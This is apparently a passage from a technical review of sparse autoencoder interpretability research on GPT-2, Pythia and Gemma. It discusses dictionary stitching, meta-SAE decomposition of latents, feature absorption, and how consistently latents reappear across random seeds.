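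Stitching can also convert one SAE into the next larger one in steps. The researchers first add the novel latents one by one, which raises L0. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE lowers its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between its error and the next SAE's. The reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so the researchers swap them in. They link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE when their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents that are linked, directly or through others, form a group. In each group, the researchers replace the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's. These swaps almost always lower L0, because the larger SAE represents the same content with fewer active latents.

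Most of these swaps raise the error when tried individually, but Leask and colleagues report that the swaps along their path lower it on average. Both seem to be true, judging by the totals. The path starts at an error of 2.72 and ends at the larger SAE, with 2.22. Adding the novel latents brings the error down to only about 2.45, so the swaps together must remove the remaining 0.23 or so, which a minority of helpful swaps could do.

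Bussmann and Leask also built what they called Frankenstein SAEs by collecting novel latents from successively larger SAEs into one dictionary and retraining its decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these hybrids activate many more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, against about 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. As they acknowledge, an SAE trained with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower error and a higher L0. A commenter on the post advised always judging error and L0 together.

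The same caution applies to adding a single latent, which also raises L0. The experiment does show that small dictionaries are incomplete at the sparsity they were trained for. This is not surprising for the smallest SAE, which has only one latent for each of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations. It is more interesting that novel latents appeared at each of the four increases in dictionary size, up to 12,288 latents.

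### Groups that don't form a tree

Larger dictionaries do more than split the latents of smaller ones. Leask and colleagues found many connected groups containing one latent from the smaller SAE and one or more from the larger, which is the pattern splitting alone would produce. But they also found latents in the larger SAE that each closely resemble several latents in the smaller one, so they can't have come from splitting a single latent.

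They explain this by composition. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one per combination, and use only one. The larger SAE represents nothing new, but its sparsity penalty is lower because it uses fewer latents. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold. Each combination then links to one colour and one shape, so all 15 latents end up in a single group.

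A latent in a larger SAE can resemble several latents in a smaller one without being composed of them, if the two SAEs divide a continuous feature at different points. Suppose a small SAE covers the twentieth century with one latent for 1900 to 1949 and another for 1950 to 1999, and a larger SAE uses three latents of about 33 years each. The larger SAE's middle latent covers the 1940s and 1950s, so it may resemble both of the smaller SAE's latents. Leask and colleagues write that a latent with several close matches could be "an interpolation or composition" of smaller-SAE latents, and then investigate composition using meta-SAEs.

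Firing patterns could help show which of these has happened, but decoder cosines can't settle it. When a "blue square" latent fires, the smaller SAE's "blue" and "square" latents should both fire on the same input. When the mid-century latent fires, usually only one of the smaller SAE's two period latents should fire, one for dates before 1950 and the other for dates after. Group membership is even weaker evidence than decoder cosines, because two latents can be linked only through a third. If both have a cosine of 0.7 with that third latent, they may still be at right angles to each other.

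A reader of the original post asked whether the latents that come from a split are separate alternatives or directions that mix to span a common subspace, and proposed the days of the week as a test case. Bussmann and Leask replied that the 768-latent SAE has one weekday latent, whose direction is close to the average of the single-day latents in the 49,152-latent SAE. But the larger SAE also has latents that fire on several days, so it doesn't simply replace the broad latent with seven narrow ones, even though Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest the model treats the days as discrete.

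### Is it the size or the training run?

Leask and colleagues compare single SAEs of different sizes, so some latents may look novel only because the larger SAE came from a different training run. Their comparison of SAEs of the same size partly controls for this. In that comparison, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, so 6% would count as novel with no change in size, far below the 43% found between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents.

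I would not extend this reassurance to large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found their 30% overlap between seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Their matching rule is stricter, but that hardly explains such a large difference. EleutherAI, their research group, also reports that the share of latents missing from another seed grows with dictionary size. A stitching study of large dictionaries would need several seeds at each size to isolate the effect of size.

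The range of models was also narrow. Besides GPT-2, Leask and colleagues stitched two Gemma 2 2B SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Google's public Gemma Scope collection, and could again move smoothly from one to the other. Bussmann and Leask got similar results from a pair on Pythia 410M. All of these dictionaries are much smaller than the ones Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had up to 34 million latents.

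Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) later tested a much bigger jump in size in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. They stitched latents from SAEs with 65,536 latents into SAEs with 4,096, and classified each one by its direct effect on the error. With BatchTopK SAEs, 73.8% of the latents lowered the error, so the smaller SAE's incompleteness is not limited to ReLU SAEs or tiny dictionaries. The share was 52.7% for a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct activations from several nested portions of its dictionary as well as from the whole. It was 33.8% for their own ordered SAE, which extends the nesting to individual latents.

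Wang and colleagues conclude that more hierarchy leaves less for a larger dictionary to add. The Matryoshka result gives this little support. 35.9% of the Matryoshka latents had no effect on the error, apparently because many never fired on the limited sample. Among latents that changed the error, 82% lowered it for the Matryoshka SAE and 78% for BatchTopK. The figure for the ordered SAE is still much lower, at 34%. But a low figure can mean that the smaller dictionary missed little or that the larger one learned little of value, and on Gemma 2 2B the ordered SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction than the alternatives.

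### Do the old latents survive?

Stitching starts from the larger dictionary and looks for what the smaller one lacks. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) started from the smaller dictionary instead and found that most of its latents recur in larger ones. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They then counted how many decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAE had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. The share was 72.6% for Google's gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. When they compared activations instead of directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

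This is consistent with the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, because even if all 4,096 latents had survived, they would make up only 3% of the largest dictionary. But it is evidence against the idea that enlarging a dictionary replaces broad latents with ever narrower ones. Peng and colleagues found that larger SAEs keep a similar number of broad latents and add a long tail of specific ones.

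They explain this with a theory in which each activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$ "atoms". Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is present in an input. A dictionary with $m$ latents, trained at the right sparsity, is guaranteed to recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_{\sigma(j)}$$

where $\sigma$ ranks atoms from most to least common, so that $T(m)$ adds up the probabilities of all atoms after the $m$-th, and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary has a smaller $T(m)$, so rarer atoms qualify while the common ones stay. On this account a novel latent is an atom that has just become common enough to earn a place. The guarantee is weak: if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. In simulations SAEs recovered far more. The theory also takes for granted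 that there is a fixed list to recover.

The theory predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will eventually return, and Peng and colleagues found cases of this. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent for the initial letter "a" fires on at least 88% of inputs in each of four subgroups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). At 2,048 latents, its nearest equivalent still fires on all the "ah" inputs but on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, and separate latents cover "ab", "ap" and "as". At 131,072 latents, the SAE again has a general "a" latent, which fires on at least 93% of inputs in each subgroup, alongside the specific ones.

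However, the larger SAEs also had more latents active on each input: 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those of up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 active latents too, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. Its return in the original SAEs may therefore be due more to looser sparsity than to dictionary size. Sparsity may also have affected the GPT-2 experiments, where L0 rose by only about a quarter while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Some of the latents that appear to combine several smaller ones may exist because L0 was too low for the larger dictionaries. Repeating the stitching at several values of L0 would test this.

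*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, splitting is not evidence that the network lacks broad features. Peng and colleagues also trace splitting to the way SAEs are trained, but they expect the broad features to return with enough latents and the right sparsity. They have shown this only for embeddings, and they suggest testing it next on residual streams, where Leask and colleagues did their stitching.

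## Can latents be broken into smaller parts?

If a large dictionary gets its narrow latents by combining broad ones, it should be possible to take the narrow ones apart again. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It never sees any text or any activations of the language model. It takes one decoder direction $d_i$ at a time and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from its own dictionary:

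$$d_i \approx b + \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(d_i)\, u_m$$

Here $u_m$ is the direction of meta-latent $m$, and $g_m(d_i) \ge 0$ is its activation on latent $i$. If there were as many meta-latents as latents, each latent could have its own, and the reconstruction would be perfect but uninformative. When the number of meta-latents $M$ is much smaller than the number of latents, the meta-SAE can only reconstruct them well by finding directions that many latents share.

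Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 latents of their GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about 4 were active on each latent, so the average meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents. Because 49,152 examples is a tiny training set for an SAE, they went through it 2,000 times. Every latent counts equally in this training, however often it fires on real text.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than chance would give. Among 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a squared cosine of about $2\ln(2304)/768 \approx 0.02$ with it, so four of them would explain at most about 8%. Training would raise this somewhat.

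### Einstein in six parts

One of the 49,152 latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds its direction from six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. For the rugby latent, it uses meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, actions, Ireland, and words starting with R. For the Android operating system latent, it uses meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities, the last presumably because of Google.

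Suppose the six Einstein parts are at right angles to each other, contribute equally, and together account for 55% of the Einstein direction's squared length. Each part then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.55/6} \approx 0.30$ with that direction, far below the cutoff of 0.7 in the stitching experiments.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, named the parts. It described each latent from texts that activate it, then described each meta-latent from the latents that activate it. As a check, the researchers showed the model the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% by chance.

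So the parts carry recognisable information about the whole. But the test is fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents, and knowing the general topic is usually enough to rule those out. "Sports, Ireland, words starting with R" would pick out rugby from four random latents, but might not distinguish it from rowing. The correct latent was also among the examples GPT-4o-mini used to describe each part, which may have helped a little.

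Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, its reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

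This is good evidence that the two dictionaries represent much of the same content at different levels of detail. But it is slightly misleading to call what the meta-SAE finds "smaller parts". The part for "German" is broader than the Einstein latent, since it applies to many more inputs. And if the parts are roughly the latents of a 3,072-latent SAE, they are no more atomic than those latents.

### What doesn't follow from the decomposition

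The meta-SAE leaves nearly 45% of the variance unexplained. If a reconstruction explains 55.47% of a direction's squared length, its cosine with the original is at most about $\sqrt{0.5547} \approx 0.745$ (ignoring the average direction, from which variance is measured). Even at that maximum, the reconstruction would only just pass the usual cutoff of 0.7 for counting as the same latent. The remainder may contain whatever is specific to Einstein, such as relativity, or it may be further shared structure that a larger meta-SAE would have found. Because 55.47% is an average, some latents may be reconstructed almost completely and others hardly at all.

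A meta-SAE is also an SAE, with its own size, seed and sparsity, so there is no more reason to consider its parts canonical than the latents it decomposes. A different seed might split the "Einstein" latent into different parts. If a meta-SAE could use only two parts per latent, this limit would favor merging "German" with "scientist", just as sparsity favored merging them into "Einstein" in the original SAE. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods don't identify canonical units.

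The experiment does establish that many latents have a second, shorter description that people can also understand. This refutes the assumption that a latent with one clear meaning must be indivisible, but it doesn't mean that the latent was a mistake. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), which tries to train more atomic latents, concedes that a latent for Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

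Peng and colleagues found that most latents of a small dictionary recur in larger ones, but a latent that recurs can still be broken into smaller parts. For example, a latent for Einstein could reappear in every dictionary above a certain size and still be easy to rebuild from latents for "German" and "scientist".

### Why sparsity favours combinations

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. In their example of colours and shapes, a blue square takes two of the six simple latents but only one of the nine combined ones, and the saving can be calculated. Let $c$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit directions for "blue" and "square", and let a blue square produce the activation $x = c + s$. The simple latents each fire with activation 1, and the combined latent fires with activation $\sqrt{2}$:

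$$x = 1\cdot c + 1\cdot s = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined latent lowers an L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. An SAE with at least nine latents therefore gets a lower loss by learning the combinations, even if colour and shape are independent in the data. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* similarly argues that L1 penalties may lead latents to represent common combinations of features. TopK SAEs have the same problem, because a combined latent frees one of their $k$ places for another latent.

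If $p$ properties take $v$ values each, an SAE needs $pv$ latents to represent each value separately, but $v^p$ to represent every full combination. For four properties with ten values each, that is 40 latents versus 10,000. An SAE therefore usually has room for only the most common combinations, and for more of them as its dictionary grows.

Einstein differs from the blue square because being Einstein implies being a scientist, so an SAE can merge these two features without using extra latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this with a four-latent SAE trained on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the second latent's direction came to include the first feature's direction, and the first latent stopped firing on those inputs. This change, called feature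 absorption, let the SAE use one latent instead of two for those inputs with no loss of accuracy.

The published meta-SAE examples resemble the Einstein case more than the blue square case, because their parts are properties or associations that come with the concept. This makes them weaker evidence that SAEs on real models merge independent features.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) looks at pairs of words that are closer to independent. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should mostly keep firing when "yellow" comes before it. The paper first tests this on synthetic activations built from 70 known features. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the latents active on two features together were nearly the same as those active on each feature alone. This is compatible with the colour-and-shape argument, because 70 features form 2,415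 pairs and a latent for every pair would take a very large dictionary.

In real models the latents did not behave this way. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. Typically 20% to 60% of the original latents stopped firing, and more stopped as more adjectives were added. The pattern was similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

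Merged latents would produce such losses, since a latent for "yellow shovel" could replace one for "shovel". But Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because they saw the same trends in Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is designed to reduce it. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have represented the property and then stopped representing it. Some losses may even be correct, since a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between "a" and the noun. The experiment is a good reason not to treat active latents as a simple list of properties, but it doesn't measure how many latents are combinations.

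### Combinations, or neighbours on a curve?

A meta-SAE might also find shared parts because several latents represent the same feature. In their analysis of how SAEs cover manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that all latents for one feature have decoder directions inside the subspace that the feature occupies. A circle occupies a plane, so if an SAE has 24 latents for it, all 24 directions are mixtures of the same two coordinates. Since meta-latent activations can't be negative, four meta-latents (one for each direction along the two axes) are enough to rebuild all 24 exactly, with at most two active at a time. The meta-SAE would explain 100% of the variance, although the latents aren't combinations of separate concepts.

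Take three latents that tile part of a curve of years and fire around 1930, 1950 and 1970. If their directions lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane, then

$$d_{1950} = \frac{d_{1930} + d_{1970}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is the same equation as for the blue square, with "1930" and "1970" in place of "blue" and "square". But a blue square is both blue and square, whereas 1950 is not both 1930 and 1970. The three vectors have the same lengths and angles in both cases, so a test that uses only these decoder directions cannot distinguish the two cases.

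Current tests have this weakness. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes composition as a latent being closer to each of two others than those two are to each other. The 1950 latent fits this description, since it has a cosine of 0.707 with each neighbour, while the neighbours have a cosine of 0 with each other. The five-way description test would probably not help either. Given "years around 1930" and "years around 1970", a language model would surely choose a latent for 1950 over four random ones. Paulo and Belrose mention both possibilities in the same passage, saying that meta-SAEs can decompose latents and that different seeds may find different ways to "linearize" a nonlinear feature.

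The model's activations could show which of the two readings is correct. For each relevant input, let $a$ and $b$ be how far the activation extends along each of the two parts. If the latent combines two independent concepts, the data should contain blue circles and red squares as well as blue squares, so $a$ should be a poor predictor of $b$. On the curve of years, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so $a$ almost determines $b$. The test has to include inputs on which the combined latent doesn't fire, because every blue square has both parts. It is close to the test that Engels and colleagues use to decide whether a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible.

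An intervention would be stronger evidence. If we remove the "square" part from the activation for a blue square, the model should still treat the object as blue. But removing the "1970" part from the activation for 1950 should move the model's date towards 1930, and there is no second property that would stay the same.

For Einstein, the combination reading is much more plausible, since many Germans aren't scientists and many scientists aren't German. For latents about dates or quantities, the curve reading is at least as plausible. The 55.47% figure covers all 49,152 latents and doesn't measure how much of the shared structure comes from each origin.

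### Training latents that resist decomposition

Later work mostly uses meta-SAEs for measurement. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the variance a meta-SAE explains as a measure of how much information latents share. For the largest dictionaries, with 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK SAEs and 42% for Matryoshka SAEs. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant.

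The 55% does not replicate Leask and colleagues' 55.47%, because these meta-SAEs had one meta-latent for every four latents instead of one for every 21. The comparison between architectures is still fair, and it shows that the training objective affects how much structure latents share. The rise with dictionary size fits either interpretation, because a larger dictionary can hold more combinations and can also divide a curve more finely.

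Korznikov and colleagues tried to reduce composition directly with OrtSAE, which adds a penalty that pushes similar decoder directions apart. At each training step, it divides the latents into random groups, finds each latent's nearest neighbour within its group, and penalises the square of the cosine similarity between the two. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, this lowered a composition score based on meta-SAEs by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for BatchTopK.

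Some reduction was to be expected, because directions that have little in common are harder to rebuild from shared parts, whatever they mean. But the reduction was surprisingly small. The composition score fell by only 15%, even though the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than for BatchTopK. Most of what a meta-SAE finds may therefore be many weak overlaps, like the cosines of about 0.3 in the Einstein calculation, and probably isn't similarity between close pairs.

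Levinson goes further and trains the meta-SAE together with the main SAE. The main SAE pays a penalty for every latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and $\sigma$ sets how close it has to be to count. The two SAEs take turns, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the directions that the main SAE moves to. On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the best setting lowered the average correlation between the firing of two latents by 7.5%. It raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6% and the reconstruction error by 9.3%.

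The percentages make these gains look larger than they are. The interpretability score, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 at chance, rose only from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of matched latents improved. The 7.5% reduction in average correlation also depends on the baseline. The ordinary SAE used as the baseline averaged 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215. Compared with those four, the reduction would be only about 2%, unless Levinson evaluated them differently.

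Levinson's examples also concern another kind of non-atomic latent. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies" in both the food and the web-browser sense, and the new method gave each sense its own latent. The old latent fired when either meaning was present, whereas the Einstein latent adds several properties that all apply to the same person. Separating two meanings of a word is useful, but it doesn't show that the method can or should break up latents like the Einstein one.

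The strongest penalty tested on GPT-2 Large increased the correlation between latents by about 3% and the reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. An example would be latents that each cover a stretch of a curve, because neighbouring stretches need similar directions and pushing those apart would leave parts of the curve badly reconstructed.

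## How much changes when only the random seed changes?

Studies of dictionary size and composition compare SAEs that differ in design choices, such as the number of latents or an added penalty. A seed experiment holds those choices fixed and varies only the random starting weights. If latents were canonical, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn nearly the same ones.

### From two seeds to nine

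Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (a feedforward block) in Pythia 160M. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, which is also Pythia's training data. Under their strict matching rule, which requires encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7, 42% of latents had a counterpart in the SAE trained with the other seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents did.

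In an earlier post on what seems to be the same Pythia pair, EleutherAI reported 53% instead of 42%, using the same rule and finding the same average cosines. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference, so I would treat the 42% as uncertain by about ten points.

Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents recur across seeds, with Leask and colleagues reporting 94%. These studies used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and fewer latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 penalties, so the earlier figures were probably right for those SAEs, but they don't apply to large TopK dictionaries.

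Because a latent missing from one SAE may appear in another, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared each of the nine with the other eight. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have none. Largely the same latents must therefore lack a counterpart each time.

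The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds were trained. However, nine seeds are few for that kind of extrapolation.

### Good explanations without a counterpart

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched latents are just noise. They had a larger Llama model read 40 examples for each latent and write a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to tell 100 texts on which the latent fires from 100 on which it doesn't. Its accuracy averaged 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents that recurred in more seeds had better explanations on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well.

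One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scores 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, at a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fires on one or a few characters inside longer words, and its explanation scores 0.56. Another latent fires on definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language (score 0.91). Its partner, at a cosine similarity of 0.27, fires on punctuation and short connecting words (score 0.46).

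Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for the contrast, so the pairs don't show how common such cases are. The second SAE may also still have the information from a missing latent, because several of its latents may together rebuild the same direction. But a researcher looking for a Supreme Court latent would find one with the first seed and might find only a mixture with the second.

### Ninety-six seeds

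Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens of web text in the same order every time. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each input.

The distribution of the latents' reappearance probabilities has a large peak near one and a smaller peak near zero. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With 95 comparison runs, the evidence that some latents almost never recur no longer depends on extrapolating a curve.

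The mean probability was about 0.75, which can be read in two ways. For an anchor SAE with $N$ latents and $K$ comparison runs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share of the anchor's latents that have a match in run $k$. Both sides count the same matches, one latent by latent and the other run by run. So 0.75 is also the average overlap that a study with only two seeds would find in this setting.

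About 38% of latents fall between the two peaks. These must reappear with an average probability of roughly 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. In a two-seed study, chance would largely determine whether each of them counted as shared.

The exact shares are a little uncertain, because a second table in the same paper gives 8% unstable and 45% stable for what looks like the same configuration. The two tables may differ because they use different numbers of runs.

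### How much do unstable latents contribute?

Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and measured the damage. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so a fair test has to remove more of the unstable ones. The researchers compared removing $N$ random stable latents with removing $4N$ random unstable ones, and repeated the draw ten times for each $N$.

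They measured how much variance the remaining latents explained. They then replaced the original activation in GPT-2 with the reconstruction from those latents and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing latents can shorten the reconstructed vector, so they repeated the test with each vector rescaled to its previous length.

Removing stable latents did much more damage on both measures than removing unstable ones. Judging by the average firing rates, $4N$ unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as $N$ stable ones, so the lower firing rate of individual unstable latents doesn't explain the result. However, stable latents include more of those with very strong activations.

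This helps explain how two SAEs can disagree about many latents and still reconstruct equally well. It is less reassuring for a safety audit, because average loss over ordinary text depends mostly on common patterns. A latent that fires once in a million tokens barely affects that loss, even if it is the one an auditor needs. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to word fragments and other surface patterns, but this may not be true of larger models.

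### A control with a random GPT-2

All 96 SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so some of their agreement might come from the training procedure rather than from anything GPT-2 learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. The stable latents therefore depend on structure that GPT-2 acquired in training.

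Many latents from the random model still had explanations with high detection scores. This is possible because text has regularities of its own, and even a random network preserves some of them. The Supreme Court latent's score of 0.865 is therefore only weak evidence that it reflects something Pythia learned. Reappearance across seeds would be better evidence, but this latent didn't reappear.

### Why does another study report 0.80?

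Song and colleagues are more optimistic. For TopK SAEs they report a PW-MCC, the average absolute decoder cosine under the best one-to-one matching, of 0.818 on Pythia 160M and 0.790 on Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that high consistency is achievable. The main results used different measures on different SAEs:

| Source | Where the SAEs were trained | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
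| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean absolute decoder cosine | 0.818 |

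Song and colleagues also report the distribution of cosine similarities for one pair of Pythia SAEs. Of 16,383 matched latents, 13,640 have a cosine similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7.

The mean also gives a lower limit. Suppose this pair has the average PW-MCC of 0.818. Even if all the other matches sit at the top of their ranges, the 13,640 must average at least 0.893. No cosine exceeds 1, so if a fraction $x$ of them are above 0.7,

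$$x + 0.7(1-x) \ge 0.893, \qquad x \ge 0.64$$

This means at least 54% of all latents have a decoder cosine above 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found 75% on GPT-2, which is within the range of 54% to 83%, so the two studies broadly agree.

The 42% still looks low. Paulo and Belrose also require similar encoder rows, but their SAEs do seem to agree less, since even latents whose encoder and decoder assignments agreed had an average cosine of only 0.72. Their dictionary was twice as large as Song and colleagues' and came from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues also tried six values of $k$ between 20 and 640 and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures are closer to the best tuning can achieve than to what an untuned SAE would give.

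Matched latents that fire often are much more similar across seeds than those that fire rarely. In the Pythia SAEs, the mean cosine was 0.514 for matched latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.964 for those that fire more than 26,700 times per million.

Paulo and Belrose found a messier relationship between how often a latent fires and whether it recurs across seeds. Their most frequent latents recurred in every SAE and their rarest in none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that always recurred. EleutherAI's earlier post suggested that splitting or absorption may be the cause, with narrower latents replacing a broad one on different words in different seeds.

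Seeds can agree much less outside language models. *PhysSAE* trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and only 512 latents on the 128-dimensional activations of networks that solve physics equations. Across three seeds, the mean matched cosine was between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of latents had a cosine above 0.7. Random directions would have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.31, by the rough formula $\sqrt{2\ln 512/128}$.

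The paper interprets the low figures as evidence that the SAEs found different but equally valid decompositions. Agreement this close to chance could also mean that the SAEs had not converged on any particular decomposition. They also weren't very sparse, with 77 to 141 of the 512 latents active on a typical input. Whatever the reason, a small dictionary and an L1 penalty don't guarantee agreement between seeds.

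### Dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that, with everything else equal, larger dictionaries on Pythia agree less across seeds. EleutherAI also used a looser rule that counted latents as matched whenever the encoder and decoder assignments gave the same partner, whatever the cosine similarity. Under this rule, more than 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents still had no match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern across three models:

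| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
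| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

The larger dictionary has a smaller stable share in seven of the nine cases, which fits Paulo and Belrose's result, but a larger unstable share in only five. At layer 7 of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, both shares fall because more latents reappear only some of the time. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, the larger dictionary is more reproducible by both measures.

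Larger dictionaries are often less consistent across seeds, but not always. At layer 7 of Pythia, the share of unstable latents jumped from 9.6% at 32,768 latents to 46.8%. That jump is odd, and I would want to see it replicated before attributing it to dictionary size.

Synthetic data from Song and colleagues suggest why adding latents could either raise or lower agreement between runs. When 160 latents had to represent 80 true directions, the learned directions had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those from other runs. Several latents could match the same true direction, and different runs ended up with different sets of latents. When 80 latents had to represent 800 true directions, the average cosine was 0.75 with the true directions and 0.60 between runs, because there were too few latents to represent them all.

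Both problems can occur in one dictionary. Song and colleagues made some groups of directions in the toy model much more common than others, just as some words are much more common than others in natural text. The common groups received more than their proportional share of latents. An SAE might therefore have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones. Enlarging it would reduce the shortage but worsen the surplus, and the net effect could differ between layers. This fits the table, but we can't tell from a toy model whether it happens in GPT-2 or Pythia.

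### The number of active latents

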